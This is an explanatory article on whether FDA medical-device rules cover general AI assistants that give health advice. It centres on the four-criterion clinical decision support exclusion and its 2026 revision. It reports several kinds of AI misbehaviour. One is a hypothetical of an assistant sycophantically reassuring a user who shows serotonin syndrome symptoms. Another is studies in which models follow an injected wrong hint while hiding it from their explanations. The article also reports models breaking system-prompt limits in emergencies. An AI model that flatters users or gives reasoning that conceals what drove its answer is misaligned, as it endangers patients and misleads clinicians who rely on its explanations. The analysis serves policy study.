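# How medical device regulation classifies general-purpose AI assistants that give health advice

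## What makes software a medical device

Medical device regulation requires companies to show that products for diagnosing or treating disease are safe and work, in many cases before selling them. Lawmakers wrote much of it with physical objects in mind and later adapted it to software. General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer health questions on a very large scale, and it is unsettled how far device law applies to them.

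Suppose a woman who takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, asks ChatGPT whether she can add St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood. She should not do so on her own, because both raise serotonin activity and together they can cause serotonin syndrome, which is sometimes dangerous. No doctor checks the assistant's answer before she reads it. In the United States, no regulator had to review the system behind it either, unless answering such questions counts as a device function and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, enforces its rules on such functions.

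OpenAI voluntarily checked its models' health answers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians had commented on the models' outputs over 600,000 times in two years, and the company scores the model behind its health product on HealthBench, a set of tests with marking criteria that physicians wrote. But OpenAI helped design HealthBench and decided for itself what score was good enough.

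Many people are in this woman's position. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), from July, reports more than 300 million a week on ChatGPT alone. In January the company had counted over 230 million a week asking "health and wellness" questions, a slightly different description, so the wording may explain part of the rise. A poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Most of them wanted quick advice, and some had trouble affording or reaching care. Yam's Pew Research Center report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), lists self-diagnosis among people's reasons. Diagnosis is also the first medical purpose in the US definition of a device, but the definition depends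 on the maker's purpose, not the user's.

### The definition and intended use

The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the legal definition of a device from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A device is an instrument, apparatus, machine, implant or similar article, including a component or accessory, that meets any one of three tests. The most important test for software covers articles intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Another covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body other than by chemical action or metabolism, which roughly separates devices from drugs. The third covers articles recognised in the official US compendia.

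Section 520(o) of the same Act, added by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, excludes some software functions from the device definition, such as administrative support for a hospital or encouragement of a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. It also excludes decision support for health professionals that meets four conditions. The decision support exclusion does not cover software for patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the agency's existing digital health policies continue to apply to that software where it meets the device definition.

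Intended use is the general purpose of a product. It includes the narrower "indications for use", meaning the disease or condition and the patients the product is for. The same flat wooden stick is a device if a company sells it for holding down the tongue during a throat examination, and a craft supply if sold for making models. FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online tool for developers, describes intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The agency may look for that intent in the product's design and distribution as well as in the company's statements.

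Neither an assistant's capability nor the way people use it is therefore enough by itself to make it a medical device. An assistant may be able to produce a good list of possible diagnoses from a description of symptoms, but that ability alone does not make it a device. OpenAI states that its health product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and the fact that many people seek diagnoses from chatbots is not enough to make the product a device despite that statement.

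Basing the definition on the maker's claims is sensible, because a definition based on use would also cover search engines, medical textbooks and bathroom scales, all of which some people use for medical purposes. The approach is weaker for products that can do far more than their makers claim. To sell a blood glucose meter, a company has to claim that it measures blood glucose, but a general assistant can attract hundreds of millions of health questions even if its maker makes no medical claims.

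### Functions, not models

US law classifies each function of a software product separately, rather than the product as a whole. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". The FDA tells developers to list their software's functions and apply its questions to each one. For example, one app might contain a calorie diary for people who want to keep a healthy weight and a calculator that tells a diabetic how much insulin to inject. Only the calculator is a device function.

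Whether software is a medical device does not depend on the platform it runs on. FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* explains that the agency does not treat a phone maker as a device manufacturer merely because its phone can run a medical app.

A foundation model, the large trained model underneath an AI product, is in a somewhat similar position. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, observes that developers generally do not intend these models for use as devices, and that a different company usually adapts them for medical products. The same model could be used in both a program that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report with the patient. In August 2026 the agency said that it "does not regulate GenAI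 as such; it regulates medical devices," as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

Classifying models instead of products would cover too much, including uses unrelated to health, such as writing poems and spreadsheet formulas. It would also miss much of what shapes the answer a patient reads, because the product's maker adds its own instructions, reference sources and filters.

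A general assistant is not divided into separate functions the way the calorie app is. A reviewer can open the insulin calculator and test it, but ChatGPT uses the same text box and the same model to draft a cover letter, explain a cholesterol result and comment on a dose. No component corresponds to "giving treatment advice", so that function is defined mainly by what the company means the product for, which is again a question of intended use.

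### Risk classes, routes to market and enforcement discretion

Once a software function counts as a device, the FDA regulates it more strictly the higher its risk. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registering with the agency and reporting certain injuries and malfunctions, but most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as blood glucose meters, and the FDA can add special controls for each type of device, such as monitoring after sale. Class III covers high-risk devices, such as implanted pacemakers.

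Most Class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. Both devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the risk is low to moderate but no predicate exists, the company can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the new device can serve as a predicate for later ones. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies.

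The choice of route determines how much anyone learns about a product before patients use it. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports that close to two-thirds of AI-based software devices came through 510(k). It raises concerns about "predicate creep", in which each device differs a little from the one before and the latest ends up far from the product that reviewers first examined closely. Some AI devices have relied on predicates that used no machine learning. In 2024 the FDA expected this route to be awkward for generative AI, because a generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a non-generative predicate with the same intended use. Even so, in December 2025 the agency granted 510(k) clearance to a narrow, clinician-supervised function that uses a language model.

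Many products fall between those that are not devices and those that the FDA reviews as devices. Under a policy called enforcement discretion, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain products that may well be devices but pose little risk. Their makers do not have to register or apply for review. The policy describes what the agency intends "at this time", so the agency can change it without new legislation.

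The FDA's nineteen published examples include software that lets a user enter a herb and a drug and check whether the literature reports an interaction, which is nearly the same as the sertraline question. They also include a symptom checklist that returns a list of possible conditions and a questionnaire that suggests what kind of health care facility to visit. The FDA's 2024 paper places products that analyse an individual's case and give patients a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation at the far end of the range. Those products are devices, and the agency does intend to regulate them.

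### Why a general assistant fits badly

The FDA has considered what happens when a developer rebuilds the herb-and-drug tool with generative AI. The old version has two boxes to fill in and a fixed store of published findings. The new version may have the same intended use, but without enough control over the model, it could, unlike the old one, go on to suggest a different herb and drug as treatment, which looks like a new, undeclared device function. It could also make up an interaction or deny a real one, which the old version could not do. Such false answers don't change what the product is for, and the FDA says that a product that gives them may still not meet the definition of a device.

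The input is also open-ended. A tester can work through every herb and drug on the list when there are only two boxes to fill in, but the woman in the example can write anything, in any order, and may or may not mention her age and her other tablets. The FDA considered it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input, and noted that a slight change of phrasing can change the answer. Even repeating the same words does not guarantee the same answer, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence that later answers will be correct. Ong and colleagues note that output can vary even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that should make a model pick the most likely next word every time.

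The breadth of tasks also creates a legal problem. To put a device in a risk class, the FDA has to know its intended use, and the agency conceded in 2024 that this is hard when the use is very broad or the maker cannot keep the product within it. Even a program meant only to summarise a doctor's conversation with a patient may go beyond that use by adding a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned. Ong and colleagues write that existing rules developed around AI built for specific medical decisions, whereas people often use language models for tasks they were not designed for. They expect many such products to fall into a grey area.

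A conversation can also shift gradually from general information to treatment advice. A user might ask what St John's wort is, then whether it interacts with sertraline, then whether she could halve her sertraline dose and take both, all without leaving the page or switching to another feature. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, lists conversations that shift towards recommendations or instructions among the settings on which the FDA wants advice.

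Finally, the product can change over time, because many companies build health products on a foundation model that another company trains and updates. The FDA has long held that a device maker using bought-in software gives up control over that software's life cycle but remains responsible for the result. The maker may not know what the foundation model's training data contained or what changed in the latest version. As of November 2024, the agency had not authorised any device with an "unlocked" model, one that keeps learning in use.

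OpenAI is in a different position with ChatGPT because it makes both the model and the product, but its updates still change the answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as a substantial step forward on health questions. The change may help users, but it also means that evidence about the previous model would have been about a product that many people were no longer using.

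The FDA has not said whether such functions are medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, criticises the FDA's August paper for giving no guidance on whether a particular function is a device, although the paper offers a way to grade the risk of generative AI devices.

### Errors of knowledge and alignment failures

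An assistant can give the woman a bad answer for two quite different reasons.

If an AI assistant wrongly tells a user that St John's wort and sertraline do not interact because the model never learned about the interaction, or learned something false about it, this is an error of knowledge. Better training data would help, and so would letting the model look up the combination in a reliable source.

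Now suppose the model does have the facts. When asked directly, it names serotonin syndrome and lists tremor and sweating among the signs. But the woman only writes that she has been taking both for a week, that her mood is the best it has been in months, and that she feels a bit shaky and sweaty but is sure it is nothing. The assistant says how glad it is and agrees that it is probably nerves. This is an alignment failure, meaning that the model has the knowledge to do better but behaves in a way that departs from what the user needs or what the developer intends. More pharmacology in the training data might not fix it, because the more likely cause is that training rewarded the model for answers people like.

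One way to tell the two apart is to put the bare question to the same model in a fresh conversation. If the model gets the facts right there and errs only on the hopeful, chatty version, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the error. Some errors involve both problems. When a model invents a study to support its answer, it lacks a fact and also fails to disclose the gap, which would be a fault however much information the model had.

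The FDA and OpenAI, the largest developer, make a similar distinction between what an assistant knows and how it behaves. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August 2026 paper lists knowledge of guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions, resistance to over-reassurance, and false confidence on contested or outdated information as separate things to test. The gains that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Instant include recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty, which are mostly matters of conduct.

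Ong and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested language models on simple written cases, licensing exams and sets of medical questions with answers. An exam question about St John's wort and sertraline would expose a model that lacks information about the interaction, but not one that has the information and still reassures the user.

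## The US exclusion for clinical decision support, applied to a chatbot

Suppose the woman's doctor, instead of the woman, asks ChatGPT whether a patient can take sertraline and St John's wort together. The answer may be identical, but US law treats software for doctors differently from software for patients. The decision support exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers only functions that advise health professionals and meet four criteria. The FDA calls such a function non-device clinical decision support (CDS). Its maker needs no clearance and does not have to send the FDA evidence that it works.

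A company needs the exclusion only if it intends its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, so one that promotes a language model to doctors for clinical decisions has a strong reason to claim it. According to *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, the American Medical Association reported that 81% of physicians used AI in practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, although that includes tools for paperwork and scheduling.

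### The four criteria

A function has to meet all four:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
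4. The maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it is the best available indication of where the agency will intervene.

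The FDA reads criteria 1 and 2 as covering the software's inputs, and criterion 3 as covering who receives the output and how directive it is. A list of treatment options, ranked or not, meets criterion 3, as does a list of next steps to consider. A specific diagnosis or an instruction to give one specific treatment fails it, because the FDA does not count either as supporting the professional's decision.

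The FDA's most detailed advice is about criterion 4. It recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs the software needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm generally works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should present each of its recommendations with the relevant facts about the patient and note anything missing from the record. Makers can choose another approach if professionals can still review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves.

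The concern behind criterion 4 is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt her to. The FDA holds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails criterion 4.

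Even if a function meets all four criteria, the exclusion does not cover it if it fits the Act's description of a Class III device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also remove a function from the exclusion, after a public comment period, if the Secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

The statute's wording has not changed since 2016, but the FDA has changed its interpretation, which it had last set out in 2022. Many of those affected by the 2022 interpretation criticized it, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026).

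The largest change concerns single recommendations. When a doctor has only one reasonable option, software that named it would fail a strict reading of criterion 3, but might pass if it added poor alternatives. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the function is still legally a device. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* gives the example of treatment plans, which the FDA ruled out in 2022 but is now open to if a physician reviews the plan. The FDA declined to define "clinically appropriate", as KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) points out, which leaves developers to decide when a single answer is justified.

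The FDA also moved time pressure from criterion 3 to criterion 4. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no change in the agency's overall approach and notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. But the move does exclude urgent functions from the new discretion, because they fail criterion 4 and the discretion covers only functions that fail criterion 3 alone. The text of 6 January still linked time pressure to criterion 3 in at least one place, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The FDA deleted such a reference on 29 January.

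The agency illustrates the new policy with pairs of functions for health professionals that differ in one respect:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still oversees as a device | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same, for the next 24 hours | Too urgent for independent review (criterion 4) |
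| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Too urgent for independent review (criterion 4) |
| One named antibiotic, from symptoms and recent history | The same, with spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyses a signal (criterion 1) |
| A draft report with a specific diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | The same, using information that nobody can trace to accepted sources | Unverifiable information (criterion 2) |

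The change to disclosure is smaller. The FDA now advises makers to avoid information overload by putting the facts that matter most for the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate. This may mean less text on the doctor's screen, but it does not let makers disclose less overall. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online meeting for industry in March, FDA staff said the recommendations on criterion 4 had not fundamentally changed.

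### A chest-pain question from a physician

A company might sell a chatbot to doctors as a diagnostic aid. A physician in an ordinary clinic types that a 58-year-old man has had chest tightness when climbing stairs for two months, and that it passes when he rests. She adds that he smokes and that his blood pressure today is 150 over 90. She asks which causes to consider and which tests to order.

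The chatbot's function meets criterion 1 here because she has typed words and a few numbers, and one blood pressure reading from a clinic visit is not a pattern. It would still meet the criterion if she added that the report of his electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, describes a normal rhythm. If she uploaded the tracing itself for the chatbot to interpret, the function would fail criterion 1.

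Age, symptoms, smoking and blood pressure are the sort of information that doctors exchange about a patient, so they meet criterion 2. The criterion also requires the general medical knowledge in the answer to come from accepted sources, which is harder to establish for a language model.

Under criterion 3, the form of the answer matters. The chatbot offers options if it lists stable angina, acid reflux and muscle strain in order of likelihood and suggests three tests. Replying that the man has stable angina and should start a beta blocker is instead a specific diagnosis and a treatment directive. The new discretion would help only if no other option was clinically appropriate, which is hard to argue for chest pain with several plausible causes.

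In one FDA example that is close to what a chatbot does, software suggests several possible diagnoses in some cases and only one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on this software. So a chatbot need not always list several diagnoses, but it must give a single one only when the alternatives are highly improbable. That requires calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

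As for criterion 4, the man has had his symptoms for two months, so the doctor has time to think. It is harder to say whether a language model can show her the basis for its suggestions, and a later part of this section returns to that question.

If the man is instead in front of her, sweating, with pain that began twenty minutes ago, the function fails criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. A very similar FDA example is software that uses written ECG reports and cardiac enzyme lab results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. This software analyses no image or signal, but it is still a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

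FDA staff added in March that an acute-care setting does not by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails criterion 4. That leaves room for judgement, but it does not help a chatbot much, because a doctor can ask the same chatbot about a decision due in two months or one due in twenty minutes. To qualify for the exclusion, a maker would have to limit the intended use to decisions that can wait, and would still need a way to handle doctors who ask about emergencies.

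### The same question from a patient

Suppose the man with the two-month history types the question himself, giving the same facts. The chatbot may give the same answer, but the function now fails criterion 3 because the person receiving the recommendation is not a health professional. The FDA states that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Such functions also cannot meet criterion 4, which requires that a health professional be able to review the basis for the advice.

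No improvement to the answer would make the exclusion apply, even if the chatbot gave a careful ranked list, cited a guideline for every item and urged the man to see a doctor. A doctor's oversight would not change this either. At the March meeting, FDA staff were asked about software in an ultrasound device that a patient operates under medical oversight. They answered that the software fails criterion 3 if it makes recommendations to the patient. The guidance gives a similar example of a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take before a meal, which fails because the user is a patient and also because the decision is time-critical.

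The distinction makes sense because the exclusion relies on a trained reader to catch the software's mistakes. If the chatbot lists acid reflux first, the doctor still knows that a smoker with chest tightness on exertion needs a cardiac work-up, but the man himself may just feel relieved and buy antacids.

This does not by itself make ChatGPT a device, because the FDA's statement still depends on the maker's intent. Consumer products rely instead on other FDA policies, such as those on enforcement discretion and wellness products. Covington and KevinMD both note that the 2026 revision contains little about consumer tools. The FDA has promised to add examples to its other policies as decision support for patients develops.

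The FDA defines a health professional as someone whom a state or other authority has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, which includes nurses, pharmacists and social workers as well as doctors. A company could restrict its chatbot to people whose licences it has checked. But a general-purpose assistant is open to anyone and usually relies on users to describe themselves truthfully, so a patient who wants a franker answer can claim to be a doctor.

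### Photos, glucose readings and unverifiable sources

Doctors can also give a chatbot photos as well as typed notes. Suppose the physician photographs a rash on a patient's arm with her phone and asks the chatbot what it might be. The FDA counts a photo as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason, so the function fails criterion 1.

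The chatbot would still be a device even if its answer were cautious. The guidance gives the example of software that analyzes an abnormality in an image and produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A ranked list is acceptable under criterion 3, but the software is still a device because it analyzes an image. If the physician instead describes the rash in words, as an itchy ring with a clear centre, the chatbot receives medical information and the problem under criterion 1 disappears. This is somewhat odd, since her description may leave out the detail that matters, but it does mean that a trained person has already interpreted the rash.

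A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which measures glucose repeatedly through the day, are a pattern. The FDA gives the example of software that checks these readings every 30 minutes for signs of low blood sugar and notifies the patient's health professional. The software fails criterion 1 because it analyzes a pattern, and it fails criteria 3 and 4 because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision.

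The agency acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling, and its examples show roughly where it draws the line. Software that uses a lung patient's average number of steps per day or interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel can qualify for the exclusion. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements or five successive intervals between heartbeats cannot. A chatbot has no natural way to stay within this limit, because if a doctor pastes in two weeks of sensor readings, the model receives them as text, like any other input.

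A chatbot could in principle combine an excluded function for typed questions with a device function for photos and sensor data, if its maker could keep the two functions separate.

A general-purpose chatbot may also fail criterion 2. The FDA accepts general medical information that is independently verified as accurate and reliable, omits nothing material, and is supported by evidence such as peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines. Software that drafts a diagnosis from information of unknown origin does not qualify, as the table above shows. A general language model is trained on a huge mix of text, and its maker may not be able to trace a particular statement to any of it.

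How serious this is depends on what counts as the information the software uses. If that information includes the training text, a general model will have difficulty meeting criterion 2. If it means only the documents the product looks up when it answers, a company could restrict the chatbot to recognised guidelines and reasonably argue that it meets the criterion. The FDA has not chosen between these readings in its guidance.

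### Can a language model meet criterion 4?

When asked how criterion 4 applies to language models, FDA staff said at the March meeting that a function using one may meet the criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This mostly repeats the criterion, but it establishes that the agency does not regard language models as ineligible in principle. Staff said they had no specific recommendations on what kind of usability testing would demonstrate independent review, although the FDA may ask for such testing if it doubts that a function qualifies.

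The basis for a recommendation is clear in simpler software. A doctor can look up the study behind a risk calculator's formula, for example. By contrast, the FDA describes software that uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. This software fails criterion 4, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

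Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for clinical AI, argues that a doctor cannot review the basis for a language model's output by asking the model for its reasons. The real basis is a long series of probability calculations that no doctor could inspect. The model's explanation, though fluent, is more output from the same process and may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Xu adds that citations may be false or misleading, and that a single confident recommendation hides the model's uncertainty.

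Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. They can test this without looking inside a model, by changing something in the question and seeing whether the answer and the stated reasons change with it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and quoted words from the question as the basis for each step. The researchers then blanked out those words, one step at a time, and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

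This result looks worse than it is because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If a man has chest tightness on exertion, relief with rest and a history of smoking, angina remains the best guess after someone deletes any one of these clues, even if the model used all three. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

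Their other main test, which is more troubling, added a line to each question saying that a wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. The explanations gave medical reasons for the answer, and in most cases a reader could not have told from them that the hint had changed it.

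A doctor who writes "I think this is reflux, do you agree?" is also giving a hint. If the model agrees because she suggested it, but gives only clinical reasons, she will take its answer as independent support for her view, which is close to the opposite of independent review. But her hint is much milder than a statement that option B is correct, so the effect in a clinic could be a good deal smaller.

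Other studies suggest the same of weaker models. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models, most of them small or old by now, on 150 exam questions. When they removed the clinical concepts that each model had cited, only 23% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They take this as evidence that models often get the right answer through shortcuts and justify it afterwards. Correct answers may also come mostly from easy questions with plenty of clues, while an unsure model may change its answer whatever is removed.

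Changing a fact in the question avoids some of this ambiguity. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues, a separate team from the liability article's author, edited medical questions by reversing the severity of an illness, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex. In one case they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", and the model went on reasoning about the acute form. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of such edits. Two clinicians who checked a sample judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of cases, so the unchanged answers are generally not errors, but it is worrying that the written reasoning so often omitted a new clinical fact. Most of these models were small, open and far weaker than the best of 2026, and the commercial models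 did not reveal their reasoning text.

None of this evidence comes from a doctor's actual conversation with a current model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes the work by Afolabi and colleagues as a workshop-scale study limited to multiple-choice questions. The review also explains that ordinary accuracy tests cannot show whether a model's explanations are reliable, because a model can give a correct and complete answer that did not result from its stated reasoning. A model could therefore have excellent validation results, which the FDA recommends disclosing under criterion 4, and still give unreliable explanations.

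### Are citations and clinician review enough?

A good reply is that a doctor needs to know whether the recommendation is right for her patient, not how the model arrived at it. If the chatbot suggests a stress test and links to the relevant paragraph of a cardiology guideline, she can compare that paragraph with her patient's symptoms. If they match, she has a sound basis for ordering the test, even if the model suggested it for an irrelevant reason.

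This also seems the more natural reading of the FDA's position. The FDA asks makers to describe the general approach, which may be an AI technique, at a level of detail that suits the user, but it does not ask them to expose a model's internal workings. In its examples of functions that pass, the doctor sees the guidelines or studies and how the patient's details match them. One function that fails ranks treatments for depression without making the full studies available or identifying those that best match the patient. A maker could correct that with better citations.

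Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* reports that supplying guideline text this way makes answers easier to verify and reduces invented content. It also cites evidence that answers were still less accurate and less safe than experts' decisions in common cases of high blood pressure.

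The reply has two weak points. One is that, as Xu points out, a model may cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support, and the doctor will discover this only if she opens it. If she has to open every source, the chatbot saves her little time. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, a law firm's note to clients, also warns that companies with products based on language models should consider whether training data is accessible enough for professionals to complete an independent review.

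Citations also support only what the answer contains. If the chatbot fails to mention a narrowed heart valve as a possible cause of the man's symptoms, even accurate references for angina and reflux will not reveal the omission. The FDA associates this kind of error with automation bias.

The other weak point is that clinicians may not review the output carefully. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* offers some evidence from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model was built into the electronic records between July and September 2024. Physicians later examined 1,469 encounters. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them and included invented content in 3.4%. But the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and clinician review failed to keep 67 of those recommendations, more than half,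 out of the final notes.

The same system also led clinicians to fully correct a risk in their original notes in 118 encounters. It may well have benefited patients on balance, although the study examined records, not patient outcomes. But a tool can be useful overall even if its users don't review its output independently. The Kenyan clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, which would be fine where the notes were already good but less so elsewhere.

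Under US law, a product would not automatically lose its exclusion if doctors reviewed its advice poorly in practice. Criterion 4 depends on whether the maker intends the software to enable review, and the maker first judges this itself. Companies can ask the FDA for its view beforehand but do not have to. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but it does not suggest testing whether doctors catch harmful advice or whether the model's explanations omit what influenced its answer. A language model could therefore qualify for the exclusion and still have the failures that these studies describe.

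### Instructing a model to stay within the criteria

If the exclusion depends on the form of the answer, a company might try telling the model to stay within the rules. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024.

They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, used in an outpatient physician's office. They said it could give a health professional information or recommendations, but must not replace or direct the professional's judgement. They explained that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency. In another version of the experiment, they added 48 examples of device and non-device functions, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

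The researchers tested five scenarios, in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each one, the model first received a routine question about preventive care and then a question about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, the researchers tried a plea they called the "desperate intern", in which the user begs for help and admits to not knowing what to do. They ran every scenario five times, so each percentage for a model is based on 25 responses.

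On preventive care, both models ended up within the rules every time. With the shorter instructions, Llama-3 did begin a device-like answer in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, before replacing it with an apology. The emergencies went differently:

| Share of responses that were device-like | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
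| Desperate intern, rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rate in the emergencies. A plain question was usually enough without the intern's plea, and GPT-4's rates were lower after the plea.

Device-like output can be the right advice. For an overdose, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services, starting cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and giving naloxone, the drug that reverses opioids. This breaks the rule against specific directives, but a bystander should hear it. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have offered a list of considerations when the patient needed immediate help. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between the legal category and the user's needs as much as it shows the models' failure to follow instructions.

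Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept in full because their table of selected responses lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an opioid overdose, and it can harm a patient whose stroke is caused by bleeding.

The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covered two models and two styles of instruction, outside any real clinical workflow, and compared the answers with non-binding guidance. It also tested general models on a use their makers did not intend, so the results cannot show that either product was legally a device. But the study did find that written instructions were a poor way to keep these two models within the exclusion. The 2026 revision would do little to change that, because the new discretion does not extend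 to time-critical decisions.

The models are now very old. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) reported the same rates for the shorter instructions, but it described an earlier version of the same experiment, so it is not a replication. Nobody appears to have published a replication with newer models. Newer models generally follow instructions better, which should lower the rates. But their makers have also worked on getting them to recognise emergencies and tell people to get help, which could justifiably keep the rates high.

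Weissman and colleagues want better methods of confining a model to an approved use without losing its flexibility. They also suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support that is not tied to a particular disease or task, though they concede that nobody yet knows how best to show that such broad support is safe. One possibility is to authorise the company instead of each product, which would avoid testing every use but give less assurance about any one of them.

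They also identify a type of user who fits none of the law's categories. The exclusion covers software for health professionals, and the FDA's other policies deal with patients and their caregivers. A bystander who finds someone collapsed in the street and asks a chatbot what to do is none of these, and the most useful answer is a direct instruction.

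## ChatGPT Health and the consumer routes out of device regulation

The decision support exclusion does not cover software that advises patients, so a company offering health features to the public needs another way to stay outside device regulation. The best-known such product is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA revised its policy on wellness products.

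### The product and how it changed

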